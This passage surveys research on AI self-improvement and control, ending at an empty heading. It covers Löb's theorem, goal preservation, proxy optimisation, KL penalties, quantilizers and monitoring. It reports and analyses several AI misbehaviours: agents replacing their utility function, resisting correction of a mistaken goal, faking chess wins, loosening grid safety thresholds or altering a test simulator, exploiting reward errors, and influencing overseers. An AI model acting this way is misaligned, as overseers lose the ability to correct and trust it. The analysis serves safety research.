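Engineers often use formal proof when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. Researchers have therefore asked whether an AI system could prove that its successor is safe without examining each action the successor might take.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

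*Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* describes a parent AI that reasons in a proof system F. Before running its successor, the parent tries to prove that any action the successor recommends is safe. The successor is assumed to rely on F too, and □P means "F can prove P".

1. The successor takes an action b only after proving in F that b is safe.
2. The parent knows this, so it knows that if the successor takes b, then □(b is safe).
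3. To conclude that b really is safe, the parent needs □(b is safe) → (b is safe).
4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if F proves □P → P, then F proves P.
5. The parent can therefore take step 3 only for actions that F already proves safe, without any appeal to the successor's reasoning.

A consistent system of this kind cannot prove that its own reasoning is sound, a limit that *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* also describes. The parent therefore cannot conclude that its successor's reasoning is sound just because the successor reasons the same way, so it is back to checking the successor's actions one at a time.

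To prove Löb's theorem, suppose that F proves □P → P. Sentences in F can refer to their own provability, so there is a sentence L that F proves equivalent to □L → P. If F proves L, it also proves □L, because any proof in F can be verified in F. Together these give P. This argument can be formalized in F, so F proves □L → □P. Combined with the starting assumption, this gives □L → P, which is equivalent to L. F therefore proves L, so it also proves □L, and hence P. If P is "0 = 1", the theorem yields Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

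Researchers have found several partial ways around the obstacle. In the simplest, each successor uses a weaker proof system than its parent. A system F₂ can include the assumption that F₁ is sound, and F₁ can include the assumption that F₀ is sound. A parent using F₂ can then approve a successor that uses F₁, which can approve one that uses F₀. This suits a system that is supposed to keep improving poorly, because the proof system weakens with each generation and the chain eventually ends.

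*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes a toy model in which someone asks a program X either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, Y, as its successor. X wins if it says yes to chocolate and every later generation does too. X can also ask an oracle whether ordinary arithmetic proves any given statement. If X accepts only programs that arithmetic proves to be winners, it cannot accept even an exact copy of itself, because of Löb's theorem.

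A different rule works. Let X accept Y if arithmetic proves both that Y says yes to chocolate and that Y accepts only programs X would also accept. A copy of X passes, since it accepts only what X accepts. As long as arithmetic is sound, X would have accepted every program in the chain, so every one says yes to chocolate. X cannot prove that arithmetic is sound, so the people who set up X have to assume it. The rule also rejects a successor with a stronger proof system if that successor might accept programs X would reject, so the standard of proof never improves along the chain.

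Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the same obstacles carry over to early systems that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a better method, which learns in the long run to treat its own future probabilities as reliable. However, the method needs an impractical amount of computing, and it covers only the accuracy of beliefs, not the safety of actions.

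Löb's theorem limits what a parent can prove, but the parent could still approve a successor based on strong evidence. However, small chances of error add up over many generations. If each approval has a 99.9% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that 1,000 approvals in a row are all right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

### Whether a rational agent keeps its goal

A parent may be able to judge its successors well and still not care whether they share its goal. According to the report of a timing problem in goal preservation, discussed above, whether it cares depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues had already worked out how in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), using a formal model in which each action affects the world and also selects the utility function or policy that the agent will use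 at the next step.

One example is a chess-playing agent that types its moves into a text interface and receives a score between 0 and 1 after each move. The agent discovers a bug that lets it type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that gives everything the highest value, 1. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it calculates the value of doing so.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent scores an average of 0.5 per step if it plays properly and 0.1 if it no longer aims to play well. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a steady score of r per step has a total value of r/(1 − 0.9) = 10r.

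| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to act on | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Its present or future policy | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The policy it will have then | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug to change its goal, because its future self will then be perfectly satisfied. Everitt and his co-authors prove that such a change is optimal for any hedonistic agent. In the worst case, the agent then pursues only its own survival, so that it can keep collecting easy rewards. The ignorant agent doesn't account for how a change of goal will affect its play, so it is indifferent to such changes and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent predicts that its future self would play chess badly, so it leaves its goal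 alone.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, argued that agents will not choose to change their utility functions under some usual assumptions. His formal result showed only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. Everitt and colleagues later proved a stronger theorem. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original goal, at least in situations that actually arise. This holds even though the model lets the agent change itself in any way at any time.

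Designers who want to forecast an end state from a goal would therefore prefer a realistic agent, because its goal is stable. But that stability also makes a mistaken goal hard to correct. If the original utility function is wrong and the designers try to replace it, the agent resists. It also has a reason to stop itself from learning new values.

Keeping the goal doesn't determine how the agent will pursue it, either. Under the theorem, the chess agent could leave its utility function unchanged and tamper with the chessboard program so that it reports wins that never happened. The utility function depends on what the agent perceives, and the proof doesn't rule out the agent changing its own perceptions. The model also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each self-modification will do, while a real system could only learn or guess the effects.

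### Whether a changing system can still learn

Even if a system keeps its goal, it may change itself in ways that make its experience a less reliable guide to new cases. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) use learning theory to study when an agent that changes itself to score better on limited evidence can still be expected to do well on new cases.

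The answer depends on capacity, measured here by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples for which a family of models can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. For example, a family that classifies points on a line by whether a polynomial of degree d is positive or negative has a VC dimension of d + 1, because it can fit any labelling of d + 1 points. If a polynomial of degree nine fits ten points perfectly, we can't infer anything about an eleventh, because some polynomial in the family would have fitted the ten points however they were labelled.

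Now suppose that the agent may raise the degree whenever this improves its utility on the evidence it has. Every single change can look like progress while the capacity grows without limit. Wang, Dorchen and Jin call this conflict the utility-learning tension. Let G be the set of all models the agent could reach by following its own rule for changing itself. They prove that learning guarantees which hold for any source of data survive if and only if

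VC(G) ≤ K for some finite K.

G combines every family of models the agent might reach. Limiting the VC dimension of each family does not necessarily limit that of G. For example, a family containing a single model has a VC dimension of zero, but if the agent can move between infinitely many such families, G's VC dimension may be infinite.

The paper proposes a rule with two gates to keep the agent on the safe side. A change passes the capacity gate only if the new models belong to a fixed family whose capacity is at most K. It passes the validation gate only if it lowers the error on separate test data by at least 2ε + τ, where measured error is likely to be within ε of true error. The 2ε allows for an error of up to ε in both the old and the new measurement, so each accepted change lowers true error by at least τ. This limits how many changes the agent can make. If its error starts at 30%,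 the best possible error in the fixed family is 10% and τ is two percentage points, it can make at most ten changes.

For this self-modifying system, we can state a bound in advance and justify it. However, the bound covers prediction errors and the number of self-modifications, not the agent's effects on the world. The theorems also assume that the data come independently from a source that never changes, whereas an agent in the open world changes its surroundings and so its data. Finally, the guarantees are for the worst case. Large neural networks often perform well on new examples even though their capacity is too high for such guarantees, so an agent that exceeds the bound will not necessarily fail.

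An agent that wants a change may also gain from weakening the rule that forbids it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin require that the rule stay fixed, that an outside party enforce it, or that every change to the rule preserve the limit on capacity. They do not claim to have solved the regress that this last option creates. A parent limited by Löb's theorem has a similar problem, since it also has to rely on a checker that it cannot fully check.

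*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the tension to human oversight. Feedback from raters, written rules of conduct and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour give a system a finite number of corrections. The paper argues that if the system's capacity grows without limit, these corrections may stop generalising to new situations and feedback becomes "toothless". The theorem supports a weaker claim, that nobody could guarantee the corrections would generalise. That is still a serious problem for designers who rely on correction because they cannot foresee the end state.

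### A test of drift over rounds of improvement

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to measure whether a language model drifts from its original behaviour as it improves its answers. They gave Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, 189 tasks, split equally between programming, school mathematics and questions that test whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The system evaluated each answer and put the results into a prompt for the next attempt, for up to 20 rounds.

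Their Goal Drift Index compares the current answer with the original one. It combines changes in meaning (weight 0.38), in the statistical distribution of outputs (0.29), in format (0.21) and in vocabulary (0.12). The researchers used a small set of calibration tasks to set a threshold of 0.44. A run stopped if the index passed this threshold, if an answer broke all its constraints, or if the risk of losing earlier gains became too high.

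| Tasks | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Mean drift index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 |

The model broke none of the constraints on programming and mathematics, but broke those on truthfulness 170 times. In 91 of these cases it made something up, and in 48 it was overconfident. The drift index was flat or falling in 121 tasks and rising in the other 68. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that preserving alignment during recursive self-improvement is feasible.

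This is a weak test of that claim. One model revised its answers without being retrained, so there was no successor whose goals could differ. The index measures text, so it counts a corrected answer as drift and misses a new goal that doesn't change how the model writes. The evaluation also compared each answer with a reference solution, which an agent in the open world doesn't have.

Because crossing the threshold ended a run, the stopping rule itself helped to keep the recorded drift low. The researchers did not run the same tasks without their safeguards, so the results cannot show how much difference the safeguards made. The reporting is unreliable in places too. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one passage and 91.5% in another, although the count is 173 of 189 both times. (The higher figure is the correct percentage.)

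Sahoo and his co-authors concede some of this, noting that the index measures distance from a baseline that may itself be misaligned, and that the method may fail with deceptive or very capable systems. The most useful finding may be that constraints held on tasks where a program could easily check them, such as writing valid code, and failed on tasks where checking required knowledge of the world.

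### An AI that declines to improve itself

Bostrom counted cognitive enhancement among the convergent sub-goals, but the legal scholar Peter Salib doubts that an AI would want to improve itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that a more capable AI would threaten the AI that made it for the same reasons that it would threaten people.

He imagines an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. It builds a more powerful system to collect steel, and finds out too late that the new system has begun taking apart the original AI's hardware. Giving the successor the same goal may not help. If the original's goal counts only the paperclips it makes itself, an exact copy of that goal counts only the paperclips the successor makes. The two then compete for the same steel, and the successor is more powerful.

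Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which AI systems gain three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor. An AI that can improve itself but cannot see the danger will go ahead. One that sees the danger but doesn't know how to align a successor will hold back, and one with all three abilities can proceed safely. He argues that the dangerous orderings are less likely, because an AI of roughly human ability would understand the risk, while even people find alignment hard. He also argues that AI systems could cooperate to avoid an arms race more easily than people can. He predicts that progress will level off for a time around human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

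The argument gives us good reason to doubt that every capable system will improve itself as soon as it can. But a system that recognises the danger may still have good reason to go ahead. Suppose an unimproved AI expects to make 10 units of what it wants, while a loyal successor would make 100 and a disloyal one would make none. The AI should build the successor if it thinks the chance of loyalty is above 10%. If its developers are about to replace it anyway, it can expect to make much less than 10 by waiting, so an even smaller chance would be enough.

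Salib's prediction also assumes that the AI cares about what happens after the change, as a realistic agent does. A hedonistic agent would have no such objection to a successor with an easier goal. And the prediction covers only what AI systems would choose. An AI that helps design the next model because its developers instruct it to may never consider its own interest in the matter, and the developers may continue even if it objects.

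### Open-ended systems and the outside observer

Outside observers, unlike a parent system deciding whether to trust its successor, have to forecast a system that keeps producing things they have not seen before. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system's outputs and tries to predict later ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable.

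Let E(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t outputs. The outputs are novel if, whatever t is, the observer can always find later outputs that are harder to predict, so that for any T there is some T′ > T with

E(t, T′) > E(t, T).

They are learnable if seeing more of the sequence always helps, so that for t < t′ < T

E(t′, T) < E(t, T).

A screen of random static is not open-ended, because watching it for longer does not help anyone predict the next picture. A clock isn't either, because an observer who understands it will find nothing new. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. A stream of new mathematical proofs may be open-ended for a mathematician but no different from static for someone who cannot follow them.

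Novelty means that any prediction made before launch eventually goes out of date. An observer who keeps watching can still predict well a short way ahead, because the system is also learnable. Monitoring and correcting an open-ended system therefore works better than trying to settle everything in advance. But observers need time to learn from one output before the next arrives, a concern Wiener raised in 1960. If the system improves until they can no longer follow its outputs, it stops being learnable for them and monitoring loses its advantage.

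An open-ended system can still have bounded outcomes. Hughes and colleagues give AlphaGo as an example of an open-ended system in a narrow domain, and the rules of Go limit how its games can end.

### Two claims about the very long run

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that it would be technically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values, and to build AI-run institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Human institutions drift from their original goals because people die, change their minds and misread their founders. Digital systems can keep exact copies of themselves, consult an unchanged earlier version about what its goals meant, and restart any part that has drifted.

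The case for preservation rests on error correction. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of its goal, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted before the next check. A majority vote fails only if at least two copies are corrupted before the same check, which has a probability of about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. More copies reduce the probability further. This protects the goal from random faults, but not from a mistake present in every copy from the start or from a rival able to destroy them all. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself.

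Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen expect the opposite. They argue that selection will push self-sustaining machinery towards whatever the machinery needs, regardless of what its builders wanted. They call this substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material the machines are made of. The argument has roughly five premises.

1. AI-run machinery becomes self-sufficient, able to maintain and reproduce all its parts without people.
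2. Its parts vary as they learn, wear out, make copies and interact with their surroundings.
3. Variants whose effects help them to persist or spread become more common, whether or not anyone intended those effects.
4. The conditions in which such machinery does best differ from those people need in order to live.
5. No control system can detect and correct all the relevant effects, because there are far more of them than it can model.

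They conclude that the environment will gradually change to suit the machinery and that people will not survive. Their argument does not depend on the system having any particular goal or wanting resources or power. They intend it to apply even to a system whose designers gave it exactly the right values.

One objection is that a system with the right values would foresee this drift and prevent it. It could check copies against the original, use standard parts and forbid its machines to reproduce without permission. Animals' bodies do something similar, often for decades, when they suppress cells that multiply at the expense of the rest. Landry and Ellen reply with premise 5, which states that the controller cannot keep track of everything and is itself made of machinery subject to the same selection.

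Premise 5 requires more control than is necessary for the objection. Suppose a harmful variant multiplies 5% faster than the normal kind in each generation, and inspections remove 10% of its copies. Its numbers relative to the normal kind change by a factor of 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 per generation, so it dies out even though the inspectors miss most copies every time. But if the inspections cannot recognise the variant at all, its relative numbers grow by a factor of 1.05 per generation. Starting from one in a million, it would become as common as the normal kind after about 283 generations.

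The dispute therefore depends on whether some harmful variants would escape every inspection until it is too late. Landry and Ellen have not shown that such variants must exist. Selection also needs differences that pass from one generation to the next, and exact digital copying is supposed to remove those differences. However, exact copying protects stored code much better than it protects factories, mines and the chemistry of the air. An aligned system would have to foresee how all of these will change over a very long time, so the objection assumes the system has the kind of foresight its designers lack.

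If either claim is right, the distant future may be easier to forecast than the next century. Lock-in would hold the world near whichever goal the institution's founders chose, while substrate-needs convergence would lead to conditions that suit machines. Under lock-in, a forecaster would still have to predict which goal the founders will choose.

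## Limiting the loss and correcting along the way

Even if people cannot tell which goal an AI system will end up serving, they may be able to limit the damage from a wrong goal, as limited liability limits a shareholder's losses. They may also be able to stop the system partway, as Shannon's designer could stop his chess machine. If either approach works for systems more capable than people, premise 3 could be true without those systems being uncontrollable.

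### How a proxy becomes harmful

A system can do damage while succeeding at exactly the task people gave it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a simple model of how this happens. In the model, people want more of several attributes of the world, all of which draw on shared resources. They give a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the robot pursues it as far as the resources allow.

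A slightly adapted version with two attributes, a and b, shows the problem. Suppose people's utility is ln a + ln b, the budget is a + b = 2, and the proxy is a alone.

| a (the proxy) | b | People's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.29 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | −1.66 |
| 1.99 | 0.01 | −3.92 |

As a approaches 2, utility falls without limit, even though the proxy less than doubles. But if something prevents b from dropping below 0.5, utility stops falling at −0.29. This floor limits the loss even if people don't know how the robot will move resources from b to a.

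In the general model, if the robot's changes to the world settle down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. This is a case of abstract foresight. How bad that end state is depends on two conditions. The first, compactness, roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than any chosen level of utility. The second is that the lowest possible value of some missing attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under these conditions, utility eventually falls below the chosen level, whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the robot optimizes it. In the example, utility falls below −1 if the lowest possible value of b is less than about 0.2.

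The damage may come only after a period of improvement, so designers who judge a system by its early results may not foresee it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, none of which can fall below 0, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If revenue and quality start at 1 and diversity and well-being start at 7, utility starts at 16. Optimising a proxy that counts only revenue and quality might first bring all four to 5, which raises utility to 20. But the system continues until revenue and quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0, which lowers utility to 14.1.

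In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the general worry but not the compactness condition. He gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y, where neither can fall below 0 and limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. If the world starts at x = y = 2, the total is 4. Maximising happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, which is slightly better than the start. Compactness holds here, but people lose nothing because beauty cannot fall far enough to outweigh the gain in happiness.

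His other objection is that compactness rules out every utility function that has a worst possible value. Suppose we rescale the total x + y to lie between 0 and 1 without changing how it ranks states. The proxy still pushes the world into the same corner, but the theorem no longer applies. It would be odd if a proxy could fail only when there was no limit to how bad things could get.

Neth suggests a condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some feature missing from the proxy starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing. In the example with logarithms and a floor of 0.5, Actual Balance holds if the world starts at a = b = 1, because optimising the proxy lowers utility from 0 to −0.29. It fails if the world starts at a = 0.4 and b = 1.6, because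 optimising the proxy raises utility from −0.45 to −0.29.

Actual Balance is more plausible than compactness, but it predicts only that there will be a loss, not its size or timing. The floor is the most useful part of the model for designers who want to limit the loss. However, the attributes that most need a floor are the ones missing from the proxy, often because nobody thought of them or could measure them.

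### How much designers would have to specify

Designers might try to make the proxy cover everything important. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much information about people's preferences this would take. Their agent knows its environment and chooses whatever scores highest on a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes.

They compare its results with two others. An agent that knows nothing achieves little but does little harm, like a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. An agent that expertly pursues an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world into something people could not live in. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it is below a threshold set between these two. They prove that a proxy that avoids catastrophe must contain at least

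D / p

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the safety threshold is above the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. The division by p is there because a safe outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the proxy also has to rank a long list of alternatives correctly.

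Suppose the threshold is 0.5, pursuing an arbitrary goal gives 0.01, and p is one in a billion. D is then about 2.3 bits, and the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or a little under 300 megabytes. That is a lot of human judgement but not an absurd amount of data. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy might need millions or billions of them. For D to be that large, safe outcomes would have to be extremely rare among those an arbitrary goal leads to.

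The theorem also assumes that knowing whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but argue that the requirement may stay just as large because a group may be no easier to reach than its members. This seems doubtful in their own example, a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. "The grid keeps running much as it does now" describes a group of outcomes that an agent could reach in almost any environment, even though nobody could steer the grid towards one exact sequence of log entries.

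The example is more persuasive about how a proxy can fail. If the agent is scored on having few outages, it may loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns. If the code must also pass tests in a simulator, the agent may change the simulator. People could forbid each trick after noticing it, but they could not list all of them beforehand.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on uninformed behaviour if the agent optimises it gently enough. A proxy that is dangerous for a very capable agent may therefore be useful to a restrained one. The proof shows only that a suitable proxy and level of restraint exist, so designers would still have to find them.

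### Penalties for unfamiliar behaviour

Developers of language models already use a form of restraint. When they train a model to earn a high reward, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a base policy, the way the model behaved before this stage of training. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The model is supposed to maximise

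(expected reward) − β × (KL divergence from the base policy),

where a larger β keeps it closer to its old behaviour.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this may not help. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error, and ask how often the base policy produces very large errors. Errors are heavy-tailed if extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

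Suppose that the chance of an error above t is 1/t². A new policy could behave like the old one 99% of the time and produce an error above 1,000 the other 1%. This raises the expected reward by about 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If the policy instead produces an error above a million once in every 100,000 attempts, the expected reward still rises by about 10, but the divergence falls to about 0.00015. The policy can therefore keep its gain in reward while almost eliminating the KL penalty, by making its exploits rarer and more extreme. People gain nothing from this, because almost all the behaviour is unchanged and the rest only exploits mistakes in the reward.

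The same trick requires a larger divergence when errors are light-tailed. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), seeking errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases would give a divergence of about 10, over a hundred times as much as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, gradually relaxing the penalty raises expected true utility without limit.

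They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. They gave the models 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and gave the larger model 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would score very highly. Producing the best example 1% of the time would have given a divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

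This is reassuring about those two models, but sampling reveals little about very rare errors. Kwa and colleagues also think that independence fails in practice, and that future rewards may have heavier tails because many real-world quantities do. Even with heavy tails, training may never find the harmful policies, since other policies also earn high rewards. A reward with a fixed maximum would rule out this particular failure. But the penalty alone does not bound the loss, because it measures how often behaviour changes, not how much harm the changes do.

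### Picking a good option at random

Jessica Taylor, a computer scientist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design that limits expected harm. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider fairly safe, such as the trades that human traders make. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighted by the base probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the traders, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

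The guarantee takes only a few steps to derive.

1. Let p(x) be the base probability of action x. The quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of the total probability and scales up the rest, so it takes x with probability of at most p(x)/q.
2. Let c(x) be the harm that x causes, which is never negative. Nobody needs to know what c is.
3. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of its probabilities times c(x), which is at most the sum of p(x)c(x)/q.
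4. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

Suppose one human trade in 10,000 contributes to a crash. If q = 0.1, the chance that the quantilizer's trade does so is at most one in 1,000, however high such trades score on the proxy. A maximiser would make a harmful trade every time if that trade scored highest. The quantilizer's bound doesn't depend on predicting which trade it will make or where that trade will lead.

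The guarantee weakens as the agent becomes more selective. At q = 0.0001 the chance of a crash could be 100%, because the top 0.01% of trades might all be harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering q seems to improve performance while increasing risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. Some critics doubt that quantilizers add much, arguing that a quantilizer is roughly equivalent to a perfect optimiser whose plans must fit into log₂(1/q) bits, which is only 3.3 bits for q = 0.1.

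Small risks also add up over many trades, just as they do over many generations of successors. The problem is worse when harm takes several steps. The agent can make a given sequence of ten choices up to (1/q)^10 times as often as people do, which is ten billion times for q = 0.1. A sequence so unlikely that no human trader would ever make it could become common. Designers can avoid this by having the agent choose a whole plan at once, but then they need a base distribution of whole plans.

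It is also unclear where a trustworthy base distribution would come from for tasks no human can do. *Embedded Agency* raises this question too, and adds that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that are also quantilizers. The guarantee might then last only one generation.

A related design does not need human examples. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) moves at random until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from the states where the observed reward was high, and stays there. If a fault inflates the reward in one of 100 such states, the agent has a 1% chance of settling in the faulty one, whereas a maximiser would choose it if its reward were the highest. But the agent has to visit every state, including any from which nobody can recover, so the design only suits environments where exploration is harmless,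 as it usually is in a video game.

### Keeping a system's abilities narrow

Another approach limits what a system can do, instead of how hard it optimizes. A 2025 proposal, Bounded AI, calls for systems that are very good in one domain and too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe. Its standard example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is extremely useful to biologists, but it can't write a persuasive email or manage a bank account.

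Under the proposal, designers would specify how large a system's effects could be and how easily people could interrupt them, both inside and outside its domain, with stricter limits outside, where designers have less control. The less sure they were about the size of the effects, the more certain they would need to be that they could stop the system. This works only where people understand the domain well, so the proposal's supporters rule out automating AI safety research as a whole, but not automating the parts that people can check.

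They think such systems are feasible because abilities do not all improve together. For example, one of the strongest models of early 2025 could answer questions at the level of a doctoral student but played tic-tac-toe badly. This is weak evidence for a permanent limit, since developers usually try to remove such gaps in the next model. A better argument is that engineers can deliberately limit what a system learns. A model for drug research does not need to learn about politics or how to persuade people.

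One critic replied that we don't know how to build a system that reasons brilliantly in a narrow field but can't reason about taking over the world. The critic also doubted that developers would stop at narrow systems, because even if the leading companies agreed to, others would eventually build more general ones. Supporters hope that a useful, safe alternative would make the race for general systems less attractive. That may happen where a narrow system works as well as a general one, but many customers want an assistant that can do everything.

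A narrow model may also gain new abilities when engineers connect it to other software, so a bound on the model does not bound the whole system. Machines guaranteed to halt have a similar weakness, because the limit covers only their output.

### Guarantees from a model of the world

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wanted methods whose errors provably stay within a set margin. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues set out three parts such a method would need. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least puts a bound on the probability that it doesn't. It might show, for example, that the chance of an unacceptable effect is below one in a million.

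This bound applies to the model, and people live in the world. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, in which case nobody can put any limit on the chance of harm. The best justified bound is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1,

or slightly more than 1%. A better proof would hardly change this figure, but a better model would. For a robot in a warehouse, engineers can test the model against the machinery for years. For a system that advises a government, the model would have to predict how millions of people respond, and the specification would have to define harm to a society.

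The approach makes the task easier in one respect, because the model doesn't have to predict everything as long as it doesn't understate the danger. An engineer who assumes that a bridge will carry only the heaviest lorries will misjudge the traffic but build a safe bridge. It is unclear whether anyone can be similarly pessimistic about an agent in the open world without forbidding it to do anything useful.

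Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 to build AI that explains the world without acting in it. Their "Scientist AI" would generate theories that account for the evidence and answer questions by weighing those theories, while keeping track of its uncertainty. Developers could use it to check the actions that a separate agent proposes and block any that seem too likely to cause harm.

Suppose the system considers two theories. The first has a 99% probability of being true and gives an action a 0.1% chance of causing harm. The second has a 1% probability and gives the same action a 60% chance. The overall chance of harm is about 0.7%, so a threshold of 0.5% would block the action. But if the system did not include the second theory, it would put the risk at 0.1% and allow the action. Such a guardrail therefore depends on the system including a theory close to the truth, which is hardest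 to ensure when the agent's plan relies on facts that people don't know.

The proposal also relies on the system having no goals of its own. Training it only to explain and predict may help with that, but its answers still affect the world through the people who act on them. If it could make its predictions more accurate by influencing those people, it would matter a great deal whether its training rewarded that.

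### Changing the objective as the system runs

All these designs try to solve the problem before the system starts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who checks on the robot at regular intervals and can give it a new proxy or switch it off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot might sacrifice an enormous amount of b for a tiny increase in a, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

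They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it takes from one attribute only as much as it needs to increase another. The person can then choose a proxy made up of the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. Any progress on this proxy improves people's lives, at least while the world stays close to where it was when the person chose it.

In the example with logarithms, suppose the world starts at a = 0.4 and b = 1.6, where utility is −0.45. An extra unit of a is worth much more than an extra unit of b, so the person makes a the proxy. If the robot adds 0.1 to a each day, utility reaches its maximum of 0 on the sixth day. If the person checks after a week, utility is −0.01, and they can switch the robot off with almost nothing lost. By day 15, utility has fallen to −1.66, far worse than at the start. A robot ten times as fast would do the same damage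 in a day and a half.

The guarantee holds only if the robot's speed multiplied by the time between checks is small enough that the proxy is still good at the next check. This is close to Wiener's condition about interference. The guarantee doesn't depend on how intelligent the robot is or whether anyone could have predicted its methods. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can reach the best possible state if the robot trades off the most and least important attributes while leaving all the others untouched.

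Neth points out that choosing the right proxy at each stage requires measuring every attribute and how much each one matters, but people use proxies because they can't measure these things. He prefers a less ambitious policy, which he calls chill optimisation. People let the system pursue the best proxy they have, stop it if things get worse, and then look for a better proxy.

This policy only requires people to judge whether life is getting better or worse, but that can also be hard. Harm may appear long after the decisions that caused it. A natural disaster or a hostile rival may make things worse while the system is helping, or good luck may hide the damage it does. In the website example, people would see steady improvement at first and might reasonably decide to check less often.

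The system may also change people's judgement. *The Veto Variable* (2026) suggests that a capable optimiser's easiest way to get a high score may be to influence the people who define and enforce the proxy. The paper infers this from experiments on overoptimised rewards, which did not test it. The inference is plausible, though, because a person who can raise the score by changing the proxy is part of the environment in which the system looks for ways to raise it.

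Marklund and colleagues leave open whether continual updating would prevent catastrophe in their model. They expect it to help, because people could react to what they see, and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of and learn from its surroundings what people want. Their theorem covers only objectives that people fix in advance, so it gives no reason to think that correction must fail.

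### Optimisation that nobody can interrupt

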